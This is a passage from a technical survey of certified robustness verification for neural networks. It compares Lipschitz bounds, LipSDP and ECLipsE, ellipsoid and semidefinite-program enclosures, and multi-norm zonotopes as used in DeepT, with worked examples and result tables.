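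The already trained network in that comparison came from Lee, Lee and Park's *Lipschitz-certifiable training with a tight outer bound* (2020). According to Huang and colleagues, that paper's method propagates a ball using global norms and a box using local intervals, then finds the worst class scores over their intersection. For example, suppose two values lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and a box limits the first to ±0.2 and the second to ±1. Their sum can reach 1.41 on the disc and 1.2 on the box, but only 1.18 on the intersection.

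The box adds local information, but the ball's radius is still multiplied by the full spectral norm at each layer. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on the same CIFAR-10 architecture, ball-and-box training certified 51.3% of the images, while GloRo, which trains with the global norm product alone, certified 49.3%. Ball-and-box training had lower ordinary accuracy, at 65.7% compared with 70.7% for GloRo. On MNIST at radius 1.58, GloRo certified 50.1% and ball-and-box training certified 47.9%.

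### Bounding all the layers together

The norm product is loose because it measures each layer separately. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which bounds all the layers in one optimisation problem.

Compare two inputs again. For hidden neuron i, let aᵢ be the change in its preactivation and bᵢ the change in its output. With ReLU, bᵢ always lies between 0 and aᵢ, so bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest γ such that

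γ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

for all values of the input change Δx and the bᵢ. The output change Δy and the aᵢ follow from these through the weight matrices. For changes that the network can actually produce, the right-hand side is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ √γ‖Δx‖ and √γ bounds the Lipschitz constant.

Every term in the inequality is quadratic, so the inequality holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest γ is therefore a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem that constrains a matrix in this way. The SDP uses the full weight matrices, including their orientations. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the method covers any activation whose slope stays within known limits.

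For the two copies of the self-inverse matrix, multipliers of 5 and 1 for the two hidden neurons satisfy the condition with γ = 1.25. The resulting bound, √1.25 ≈ 1.118, is exact. If both neurons must share a multiplier, the best choice is 3, which gives γ = 2.25 and a bound of 1.5. Both bounds are smaller than the norm product of 2.618.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed both of these versions, with one multiplier per neuron or one per layer, and a third that also coupled pairs of neurons. The third was the most accurate, but a later counterexample showed that its bounds can be invalid. For deep networks, they also proposed splitting the network into blocks, bounding each block and multiplying the bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

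In the 2025 paper, Chiu and colleagues ran LipSDP on six of their regularised networks. Each time listed is for computing the Lipschitz bound once, and a dash means the run would have taken too long.

| Network | LipNaive | LipSDP, two-layer blocks | LipSDP, whole network | PGD upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 29% (0.02 s) | 29.5% (19 s) | 30.5% (62 s) | 54% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78% (875 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) | 84.5% |
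| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 39% (0.2 s) | 39% (1.7 h) | – | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 37% (0.5 h) | 38.5% (1 h) | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 33% (0.2 s) | 33.5% (1.2 h) | – | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 39.5% (0.3 s) | 39.5% (1.9 h) | – | 50.5% |

The largest gain is 2 percentage points, or four of the 200 test images. The other three regularised networks were too large even for two-layer blocks.

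LipSDP can improve little on LipNaive for these networks because their training penalised the norms that LipNaive multiplies. A network with such a small product can only keep its classes apart if each layer preserves most of the difference between them. This probably favours layers whose most stretched directions line up, and the product is close to exact when they do. In the 2026 paper, Chiu and colleagues describe the propagated ball as already nearly tight on these networks.

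Lowering the constant slightly also certifies few additional images. On MNIST ConvSmall, a 10% lower constant would reduce the required margin from about 0.34 to 0.31, so only images with margins between those values would gain a certificate. Most of the remaining gap to the PGD upper bound probably comes from using a global constant at all, since it must cover the steepest part of the network even if that part is far from every test image. SDP-CROWN, which starts from the same balls but builds linear bounds for each image, verifies more images than LipSDP on all six networks.

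Neither paper reports LipSDP on the unregularised networks, where a better constant could matter more. But even a large improvement might not be enough. If we divided the norm product of MNIST CNN-small NOR by 31, the largest reduction SeqLip could give with randomly aligned layers, an image would still need a margin of about 5.5.

### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

Recent work has mostly tried to make LipSDP faster. The 2022 paper on chordal sparsity had already split its large matrix condition into smaller ones that give identical bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, went further and turned it into a calculation that proceeds one layer at a time. Starting from M₀ = I, each hidden layer computes

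Pᵢ = WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ and then Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢPᵢΛᵢ,

where Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of that layer's multipliers. At the last layer, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of Pₙ, with n the number of layers, is the Lipschitz bound. For fixed multipliers, this is equivalent to the original condition.

The first formula is the rule for mapping an ellipsoid through a linear layer, Q → WQWᵀ, with Q = Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹. The second accounts for ReLU. Let h be the layer's output for some input in the ball and ĥ its output for x̂. Combining the ReLU inequality with the formulas gives (h − ĥ)ᵀMᵢ(h − ĥ) ≤ ρ². The layer's outputs therefore lie in an ellipsoid around ĥ with shape matrix ρ²Mᵢ⁻¹. ECLipsE carries a tilted ellipsoid through the network, although it returns only one number.

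The two versions of the algorithm choose the multipliers differently. ECLipsE solves a small SDP at each layer to find the Λᵢ for which the next weight matrix stretches the ellipsoid least. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer, equal to 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Pᵢ, and needs no SDP. If ECLipsE-Fast also replaced each ellipsoid with the smallest ball containing it, the algorithm would return exactly the norm product.

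For the two-layer example, ECLipsE gives the exact 1.118 and ECLipsE-Fast gives 1.92. In deeper networks, ECLipsE's multipliers can be worse than those that LipSDP finds jointly, because each step of ECLipsE takes only the next layer into account. Xu and Sivaranjani report bounds close to or better than those of existing methods, with speedups of up to several thousand times on deeper networks.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) also uses information about the input region to set separate slope limits for each neuron, so a neuron that is always inactive in the region can have slope 0 and one that is always active can have slope 1. This applies the idea behind Huang and colleagues' local bounds to the matrix calculation. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the value given by the network's exact matrix of derivatives, which no global constant can do in general.

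*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) rewrites the LipSDP condition in a convex form that an optimiser can enforce while the network learns, so training need not rely on the looser product of spectral norms.

Size remains the main obstacle for methods based on LipSDP, which *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as still much less scalable than the norm product, despite recent progress. For the first layer of ConvLarge, with 32,768 neurons, a full matrix Mᵢ has more than a billion entries and takes about 4.3 gigabytes in single precision, while LipNaive stores only one radius.

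## Ellipsoids with a full shape matrix

A verifier can use a tilted ellipsoid, like those that ECLipsE computes, to enclose the values that each layer can take for inputs near a particular image. Linear layers then lose no precision, so all of the loss comes from ReLU.

### The linear step

For an ellipsoid with centre q and shape matrix Q = GGᵀ, a linear layer sends each point q + Gu to

W(q + Gu) + b = (Wq + b) + (WG)u.

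These points form an ellipsoid with centre Wq + b and shape matrix (WG)(WG)ᵀ = WQWᵀ. This is the exact image for every weight matrix, even one that flattens the ellipsoid. The first ellipsoid is the input ball of radius ρ, which has q = x̂ and Q = ρ²I.

The diagonal of Q gives each neuron's range, since neuron i lies between qᵢ − √Qᵢᵢ and qᵢ + √Qᵢᵢ. The off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of neurons vary together. In the miniature network of the first section, the second layer produces a Q with rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The half-width of z₁ + z₂ is then √(2 − 2 − 2 + 2) = 0, so a forward pass with ellipsoids preserves the cancellation that was lost with boxes.

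### What ReLU does to an ellipsoid

If no neuron changes sign within the ellipsoid, ReLU is linear there and multiplies the values by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The shape matrix Q becomes DQD, and the enclosure stays exact.

If a neuron's input takes both signs over the ellipsoid, ReLU maps the ellipsoid to a set that is no longer an ellipsoid. For example, ReLU maps the unit disc centred at the origin to a quarter disc, which has two straight edges and three corners. It leaves the quarter with two positive coordinates in place, projects the two neighbouring quarters onto the positive axes and sends the last quarter to the origin.

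To continue with an ellipse, the verifier has to cover this quarter disc with one. The unit disc covers it but has 4 times the area, and a covering disc of radius 0.707 centred at (½, ½) has twice the area. The smallest covering ellipse has 1.55 times the area of the quarter disc. It is centred at (0.354, 0.354) and tilted, with a semiaxis of 0.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and a semiaxis of 0.777 perpendicular to it. So the smallest ellipse after ReLU can be tilted even when the input set is a disc. All three shapes contain points with a negative coordinate, which ReLU never outputs.

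Moving the centre of a ball helps less as the number of neurons grows. With n neurons, the smallest ball around the ReLU image of the unit ball has radius √(1 − 1/n), which is 0.707 for two neurons and 0.995 for a hundred.

The miniature network illustrates how much this loosens the bound on a margin. ReLU maps the network's segment of preactivations to an L along the two positive axes. On the ellipse of smallest area around the L, the sum of the two ReLU outputs reaches 1.89, so the lower bound on the network's output is −1.89, compared with a true minimum of −1.41. This bound is tighter than the −4 from the forward pass with boxes and slightly tighter than the −2 from the backward pass. A longer ellipse, flattened along the diagonal, would have a larger area but could bring the bound arbitrarily close to −1.41.

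### Covering the image with a semidefinite program

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, find a covering ellipsoid by optimisation. They discard the ReLU function and keep only quadratic and linear constraints that its inputs z and outputs y satisfy:

- yᵢ ≥ 0, yᵢ ≥ zᵢ and yᵢ² = zᵢyᵢ for every neuron i;
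- (yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ) for every pair of neurons i and j.

The constraints for a single neuron already describe ReLU exactly. The equation forces yᵢ to be either 0 or zᵢ, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The constraint for pairs holds because ReLU keeps two values in order and never moves them further apart. It is redundant in the exact description but can tighten the relaxation. The version of LipSDP that later proved invalid also coupled pairs of neurons, but through changes between two inputs. The constraint here uses both neurons' values at the same input, and it is valid.

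Suppose the preactivations lie in an ellipsoid with centre q and shape matrix Q. The program looks for a matrix A and a vector d such that the ellipsoid of points with ‖Ay + d‖ ≤ 1 covers all the outputs. It requires

‖Ay + d‖² − 1 + τ(1 − (z − q)ᵀQ⁻¹(z − q)) + R(z, y) ≤ 0 for all vectors z and y.

Here τ ≥ 0 is a multiplier, and R is a sum of the ReLU constraints, weighted so that it is nonnegative whenever y = ReLU(z). If z lies in the input ellipsoid, the term with τ is also nonnegative. The remaining part, ‖Ay + d‖² − 1, must then be zero or negative, so y lies in the new ellipsoid.

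As with LipSDP, this quadratic inequality is equivalent to a condition on the eigenvalues of a matrix. A standard rewriting called a Schur complement makes this condition linear in A and d. Minimising −log det A jointly over A, d and all the multipliers then gives the smallest-volume ellipsoid that satisfies the condition. The paper's matrix inequality also includes the linear layers before and after ReLU.

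The inequality has to hold for every pair of vectors z and y, including pairs that no ReLU produces, and this can remove most of the benefit. In the unit disc example, q = 0 and Q = I. At z = y = 0 the sum R vanishes and the inequality becomes ‖d‖² − 1 + τ ≤ 0, so τ is at most 1. At z = y = tv, where v is a unit vector and t is a large number, the quadratic terms in R vanish and its linear terms grow only in proportion to t. The inequality can therefore hold for all large t only if ‖Av‖² ≤ τ ≤ 1. This is true for every direction v, so no semiaxis of the covering ellipse can be shorter than 1.

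The smallest ellipse the program can find is thus the unit disc itself, which has 4 times the area of the quarter disc, while the best ellipse has 1.55 times the quarter disc's area.

If each output is also known to lie between 0 and 1, the verifier can improve the bound by adding the constraint yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) ≥ 0 for each neuron. Setting the multipliers to 2 on these constraints and 0 on all others certifies the disc of radius 0.707. Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a way to tighten R when interval arithmetic shows that some neurons never change sign. Some of the inequalities then become equations, so their multipliers can take either sign. This does not help for the centred disc, because both neurons change sign.

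### Ellipsoids for random inputs

Fazlyab and colleagues originally designed this program for random inputs, not adversarial perturbations. They assume that the input has a known mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and want a region that contains the output with probability at least p.

Probabilistic verification starts from an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability at least p. For a Gaussian input with n coordinates, mean μ and covariance Σ, this is the set of points where (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is at most the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For any other distribution with the same mean and covariance, Chebyshev's inequality gives the limit n/(1 − p). With two inputs and p = 0.95, the limits are 5.99 and 40, so the ellipse is 2.6 times as wide without the Gaussian assumption. Any set that covers the network's image of the input ellipsoid then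 contains the output with probability at least p. With a perturbation ball in place of the input ellipsoid, the same calculation bounds the output for every input in the ball.

The paper tests only very small networks, with two inputs, two outputs, random weights and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. For Gaussian inputs, it plots the 95% output ellipse together with 10,000 sampled outputs. It does not report run times or measure how much larger the ellipse is than necessary.

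*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) extends the method to account for the size of rare failures as well as their probability. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. Kishida requires this average to stay within the safety limit for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. The test is still a matrix inequality of the same form, with one row for each input coordinate, one for each hidden neuron, and one for the constant.

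A probability bound of 95% allows the remaining 5% of outputs to be arbitrarily bad, while Kishida's condition limits how bad they are on average. The input and output sets can also be any sets described by linear or quadratic functions, not only ellipsoids. Kishida proves that the two methods have the same safe sets when both use one particular ellipsoid. Neither method guarantees that no adversarial example exists, so the deterministic version remains the relevant one for a perturbation ball.

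### From one layer to many

A verifier can apply the covering program one layer at a time, using each layer's output ellipsoid as the next layer's input. The inequality contains Q⁻¹, so this works only if every ellipsoid has nonzero width in every direction. Fazlyab and colleagues ensure this by requiring that no layer have more neurons than the one before it and that every weight matrix have full rank. Many image classifiers, including ConvLarge, violate the first requirement at the first layer. That layer maps the input ellipsoid into a higher-dimensional space, where it is flat and its shape matrix is not invertible.

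For such networks, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, use a program called DeepSDP that treats all layers together. It stacks the input and the outputs of all hidden layers in one vector and combines the input, ReLU and output constraints in a single matrix inequality. It uses no intermediate ellipsoids, so the widths and ranks of the layers do not matter. The program can return the smallest ellipsoid it can certify around the network's outputs, or an upper bound on a single linear function of them.

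Treating the layers together also allows constraints on pairs of neurons in different layers, because ReLU is the same function in every layer and the inequality for pairs still holds. In the experiments, pairs within one layer brought no visible improvement, but pairs across layers tightened the bounds considerably in deep networks. A network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons has 79,800 pairs in total, each with its own multiplier, compared with a few multipliers for each of its 400 neurons. An ellipsoidal input set adds only one multiplier, whatever its dimension.

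Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with an exact solver, an earlier semidefinite relaxation and a linear programming relaxation. The networks had 10 inputs, one output and random weights, and the input set was a box of half-width 0.2. The table gives the upper bound on the output, averaged over 100 networks of each depth. Smaller values are better.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear relaxation | DeepSDP time |
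|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.8 s |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8 s |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34 s |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 79 s |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 165 s |

DeepSDP's bound exceeds the true maximum by 5% with one hidden layer and by 24% with two. With five layers, its bound is about 14 times smaller than that of the linear relaxation, which takes negligible time to compute. The exact solver has no results beyond two layers, so we cannot determine from the table how much of the bound's later growth reflects growth in the true maximum and how much is looseness. The input sets are boxes, and the ranking could be different for Euclidean balls.

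### One ellipsoid or one margin at a time

A verifier can bound each margin directly or first compute an ellipsoid around all the class scores, and this choice makes a large difference for the unit disc.

Suppose the verifier uses the same ReLU constraints as before, without the bounds on the outputs, to find an upper limit on cᵀy in one fixed direction c. For c = (1, −1), the constraint y₂ ≥ 0 gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ y₁. The remaining constraints imply that y is never longer than z, so y₁ is at most 1. This is the exact maximum over the quarter disc, attained at (1, 0). For any other direction, the verifier drops the negative entries of c and takes the length of what is left, which is again the exact maximum. Since the quarter disc is convex, the constraints are therefore enough to describe it completely. The factor of 4 in area arises because the verifier must find one ellipse, with one set of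 multipliers, for all directions.

In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) derive conditions under which DeepSDP is exact for a network with one hidden layer and a ball as its input set. They study a form of the program that replaces each product of two variables, such as xᵢxⱼ, with a separate matrix entry. The relaxation is exact if the solution has rank one, because each matrix entry then equals the product it replaced. Otherwise, the bound is loose. These results do not require the constraints for pairs of neurons.

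The theorems apply to safe sets with flat faces, each corresponding to a linear bound like the one for the disc. Azuma and colleagues note that the enclosure can still be larger than necessary if the permitted output shapes cannot represent the true set, but they do not analyze that loss. They also note that DeepSDP is often not exact and that it was less accurate than other verifiers in earlier comparisons. Their analysis covers networks with one hidden layer, so it does not rule out the looseness that builds up in deeper networks.

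An experiment with real images shows the same difference. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2021) verifies a network whose single hidden layer feeds back into itself. Its hidden values y solve y = ReLU(Wy + Ux + u), where x is the image. A monotonicity condition on the matrix W guarantees exactly one solution. Such a network needs far fewer neurons than an ordinary deep network, which makes it well suited to semidefinite programming.

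The network has 87 hidden neurons and classifies MNIST digits. One program computes an ellipsoid around the ten class scores, and the image is robust if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that ellipsoid. A second program separately bounds each of the nine margins between the correct class's score and the other scores. The table shows verified accuracy on 100 images.

| Perturbation set | Ellipsoid | Separate margins | PGD upper bound |
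|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Box of half-width 0.01 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| Box of half-width 0.05 | 0% | 24% | 82% |

The ball is an easy test, since the only image without a certificate was misclassified and a single Lipschitz constant for the whole network already certified 91%. On the boxes, the ellipsoid certifies 7 percentage points fewer images than the nine separate programs at the smaller size and none at the larger one. But it is faster, taking about 500 seconds per image on a laptop, compared with about 1,350 for the nine programs.

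The matrices in these programs have 872 rows, one for each of the 784 pixels and 87 neurons and one for the constant. Chen and colleagues report that their solver, one of the best available at the time, could handle matrices with fewer than about 5,000 rows. The input and first hidden layer of ConvLarge alone would require 35,841 rows. Verifying networks of that size requires conditions that imply the dense matrix constraint but take less computation.

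### Projecting onto half-spaces

In *Provable adversarial robustness by propagating ellipsoids*, a set of undated, unpublished slides, Winston and Wong avoid the semidefinite program by changing the network. A half-space is everything on one side of a plane, and projecting onto it moves only the points outside it, each to the nearest point on the plane. ReLU amounts to one such projection for each neuron, onto the half-space where that neuron's value is not negative. Winston and Wong replace ReLU with projections onto fewer half-spaces. They report reasonable performance on MNIST using far fewer projections than the layer's 6,256 neurons.

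Each projection folds the ellipsoid only once, so closed formulas can cover the result. The companion note, Winston (2019), in *Ellipsoid Projection onto Halfspaces*, works them out. Let the half-space consist of the points with cᵀx ≤ γ, where c has length 1. The number

α = (cᵀq − γ)/√(cᵀQc)

locates the plane relative to the ellipsoid. If α is below −1, the whole ellipsoid lies inside the half-space and nothing changes. If α is above 1, the whole ellipsoid lies outside, and the projection flattens it onto the plane, which gives a lower-dimensional ellipsoid. Between these values the plane cuts through the ellipsoid.

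For a cut, Winston borrows from the ellipsoid method, a classic algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. That algorithm repeatedly cuts an ellipsoid with a plane and encloses the part it keeps in a new ellipsoid. For −1/n ≤ α < 1 in n dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid around the part inside the half-space has

centre q − τQc/√(cᵀQc) and shape matrix δ(Q − σQc(Qc)ᵀ/(cᵀQc)),

where

τ = (1 + nα)/(n + 1), σ = 2(1 + nα)/((n + 1)(1 + α)) and δ = n²(1 − α²)/(n² − 1).

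The note misprints the denominator of σ in one list of facts but gives it correctly in its table of updates. Apart from the factor δ, the new shape matrix differs from Q by a column vector times its own transpose. Such a change, called a rank-one update, takes far less computation than computing a new matrix.

This formula covers only the part that stays in place, but the update must also cover the part that the projection flattens onto the plane. Winston builds a second ellipsoid whose cross-section at the plane is the flattened part. It then shears this ellipsoid, sliding the layers parallel to the plane past one another, so that it touches the original ellipsoid at the point furthest inside the half-space. Applying the half-ellipsoid formula to the sheared ellipsoid gives the final enclosure. The whole update still requires only a few low-rank changes to Q.

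A different construction handles the case where α is between −1 and −1/n, so that most of the ellipsoid is inside the half-space. The note is an unfinished draft, and the proof for this case is marked as still to be written. A certificate that relies on this construction is incomplete without that proof.

The unit disc centred at the origin needs no shear, because the flattened half lands on the straight edge of the half that stays. After projection onto the half-space where the first coordinate is nonnegative, the formula gives an ellipse centred at (0.333, 0) with semiaxes 0.667 and 1.155. Applying the same step to the second coordinate gives a disc of radius 0.770 centred at (0.333, 0.385). Its area is 2.37 times that of the quarter disc, because each step multiplies the ratio by 1.54. This is tighter than the basic semidefinite program's factor of 4 but looser than the 1.55 of an ellipse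 that handles both projections at once.

The formula becomes much less effective in high dimensions, where the enclosure hardly changes even when the projection removes half of the ball. If a plane cuts a unit ball in n dimensions through its centre, the true set ends at the plane, but the covering ellipsoid extends (n − 1)/(n + 1) beyond the plane. This distance is a third of the ball's radius in two dimensions and 99.97% of it in 6,256.

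Because of this looseness, Winston and Wong's method could not verify a network trained on PGD attacks. The bound became too loose when the ellipsoid crossed many half-spaces. They compare their method with the dual linear program, an earlier method that bounds the margin through a linear relaxation of the network and uses interval bounds on the neurons. It also failed on the PGD-trained network. On an MNIST network trained with the dual linear program, the two methods certified the same share of images.

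Training with ellipsoids gave better results. The table is for MNIST at radius 1.58. Robust error is the share of images without a certificate, and standard error is the share of unperturbed images that the network misclassifies.

| Method used in training | Robust error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Dual linear program | 55.47% | 11.86% |
| Ellipsoids | 42.50% | 4.36% |

Verified accuracy rises from 44.5% to 57.5%, and the network itself is also more accurate. GloRo reached 50.1% at the same radius. These figures deserve some caution because they come from unreviewed slides and the method's proofs are incomplete. The activation function also changed along with the enclosure, so it may account for part of the gain.

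The amount of computation required limited the method. Each projection needs the product Qc, which takes about n² operations if the verifier stores Q in full, or O(kn²) for k half-spaces. Winston and Wong store Q as a chain of small updates and apply the chain to c whenever they need Qc. The j-th projection applies j − 1 earlier updates of n numbers each, so the total is O(k²n). With 6,256 neurons and 100 half-spaces, this reduces the work from about 3.9 billion operations to 63 million, ignoring constant factors. The saving shrinks as k approaches n and disappears for an ordinary ReLU layer, where k = n.

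The note also proposes reducing computation by storing a factor A with Q = AAᵀ. The update for a linear layer then only replaces A with WA, and rounding errors cannot give Q a negative eigenvalue. The slides still contain no ellipsoid result for CIFAR-10, and for networks of the size used on that dataset, Winston and Wong suggest approximating the updates for a whole layer in parallel or compressing the matrix with random sketches.

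## Multi-norm zonotopes: sets that stay exact under linear maps

Much of the looseness described in the previous section came from forcing the output of each ReLU back into a single ellipsoid. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) avoid this by adding a second part to the set. The ellipsoid describes how a layer depends on the input, and the second part accounts for the errors that ReLU introduces. They call the combination a multi-norm zonotope and use it in their verifier, DeepT.

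### An ellipsoid plus a zonotope

An ordinary zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. In the plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three make a hexagon. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces zonotopes to a 2005 paper by Girard on systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour, and their first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018.

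A zonotope has flat faces, so it can only approximate a ball. The multi-norm version adds a group of coefficients that share a Euclidean limit. Its points are

z = c + Au + Bv, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 and each entry of v between −1 and 1.

The input ball has c = x̂ and A = ρI, and B starts with no columns. A linear layer sends z to

Wz + b = (Wc + b) + (WA)u + (WB)v,

which is another set of the same form. The verifier multiplies A and B by W and encloses nothing. The first part remains the tilted ellipsoid with shape matrix AAᵀ, even when W flattens it. Unlike Fazlyab and colleagues' covering program, this method needs no matrix inverse.

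The reach in direction d is dᵀc + ‖Aᵀd‖₂ + ‖Bᵀd‖₁. The half-width of a single neuron's range is therefore the Euclidean length of its row in A plus the sum of the absolute values in its row of B.

### The ReLU step

The verifier first computes each neuron's range. As with ellipsoids, the step is exact for neurons that never change sign. A neuron with a range from −p to q, where p and q are both positive, needs an approximation. Define

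s = q/(p + q) and e = pq/(2(p + q)).

The line sz lies below ReLU(z), and the parallel line sz + 2e passes through ReLU's values at both ends of the range, so it lies above ReLU(z) between them. So ReLU(z) = sz + e + ew for some w between −1 and 1. The verifier multiplies the neuron's centre and rows by s, adds e to the centre, and appends a column to B with e in that neuron's position and zeros elsewhere.

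Any other slope would make the band between the lines wider. For a slope s between 0 and 1, the difference ReLU(z) − sz ranges from 0 to the larger of sp and (1 − s)q, which is smallest when the two are equal, as they are at the chosen slope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), likewise chose the zonotope step of least area for their verifier DeepZ. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) handles activations that act on each neuron separately with the same general pattern of scaling each coordinate and then adding a new zonotope large enough to cover the error.

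In the miniature network of the first section, the two preactivations are exact opposites, each ranging from −√2 to √2. Both get slope ½ and e = √2/4. When the verifier adds the two outputs, the Euclidean parts cancel, so the sum is at most 4e = √2. The lower bound on the network's output is therefore −√2, which is exact. An ordinary zonotope that starts from the square around the input disc gives −2, and the smallest-area ellipse gave −1.89.

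### Two neurons through three layers

Applying the self-inverse matrix W, with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5), to the unit disc shows where the representation loses precision. After the first layer, A = W and B is empty. The neurons' half-widths are the row lengths, 0.707 and 1.581, and both ranges are centred at zero. The slopes are therefore ½, and the errors are a quarter of the half-widths, 0.177 and 0.395. After ReLU the set is

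y = (0.177, 0.395) + ½Wu + (0.177v₁, 0.395v₂).

The last term is a rectangle, because v₁ and v₂ vary independently. The A part still depends on the actual input. For example, if u = (1, 0), the set contains first outputs from 0.25 to 0.60 and second outputs from 0.75 to 1.54, while the true outputs are 0.5 and 1.5. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same operation on ordinary zonotopes, fixing some coefficients and moving their contribution into the centre.

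Since W² = I, a second layer with the same matrix turns ½Wu into ½u, which cancels the stretching from the first layer. The layer also turns the rectangle into a parallelogram with sides along (0.088, 0.265) and (0.198, −0.198). The resulting ranges compare with those from other enclosures as follows.

| Enclosure | First neuron, second layer | Second neuron, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 1 | −0.71 to 0.95 |
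| Multi-norm zonotope | −0.50 to 1.07 | −0.90 to 1.03 |
| Box | 0 to 1.14 | −0.79 to 1.06 |
| Ball | −1.14 to 1.14 | −2.56 to 2.56 |

The multi-norm zonotope has the tightest upper limits, but the box has the tightest lower limits and the narrower range for both neurons. This is because the line sz is negative when z is negative, so the zonotope includes negative outputs, which ReLU never produces, while the box has a lower limit of zero.

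The B part accounts for more of each range as depth increases. If the network continues with another ReLU and the same matrix, the half-widths split as follows.

| Layer | First neuron, A part + B part | Second neuron, A part + B part | Shares from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 + 0 | 1.581 + 0 | 100% and 100% |
| 2 | 0.500 + 0.286 | 0.500 + 0.463 | 64% and 52% |
| 3 | 0.217 + 0.321 | 0.529 + 0.650 | 40% and 45% |

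This dilution can be much faster in wide layers. If n preactivations fill a ball of radius r around zero, ReLU halves the Euclidean part and adds an error of r/4 to each neuron. Along the diagonal, where all neurons count equally, the Euclidean part then reaches r/2 from the centre and the box part reaches √n·r/4, which is 2.5r for 100 neurons. The centre of that 100-neuron set has also moved 2.5r along the diagonal, so the whole set reaches 5.5r from the origin, while the true outputs reach only r.

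Ball-to-ball propagation gives exactly r in this case. A multi-norm zonotope thus avoids the geometric loss at linear layers but can be less precise than a ball at ReLU. Which set is tighter overall depends on how unevenly the layers stretch their inputs and on how many neurons change sign.

### Keeping the number of terms down

A always has one column per input coordinate, but B gains a column for every neuron that changes sign. After L hidden layers of n neurons, B can have Ln columns, and each later linear layer must multiply all of them. For the first layer of ConvLarge, A has about 100 million entries, or 0.4 gigabytes in single precision. The ReLU after it adds up to 32,768 columns to B.

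*Ellipsotopes* (Kousik, Dai and Gao, 2021), a paper on computing which states a moving system can reach, describes the usual way to reduce the number of generators, which is to enclose the sum of some of them, often the shortest, in a box. The box needs only one generator per coordinate, however many it replaces. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* also recommends occasionally removing generators by a heuristic to keep verification fast.

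The box preserves each neuron's range but loses the relations between neurons. In the example above, B has four columns at the third layer. Enclosing them in a box reduces them to two and keeps the half-widths at 0.321 and 0.650. But the B part's contribution to the sum of the two neurons rises from 0.731 to 0.971, because some terms no longer partly cancel.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) stores a box separately from the rest of the zonotope, using one number per neuron instead of a full column. The method is for iterative computations such as the feedback networks that Chen and colleagues certified, where a verifier may apply the same layer many times. The verifier must also check whether one set lies inside another, and the method's fast test for this requires an invertible generator matrix, which restricts the method to sets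 that are not flat.

### DeepT and transformers

Bonaert and colleagues developed the representation for transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer represents each word as a vector, called an embedding, and updates these vectors by self-attention. Self-attention takes dot products between vectors and passes them through softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The dot product is not linear here because both of its vectors can depend on the perturbed input.

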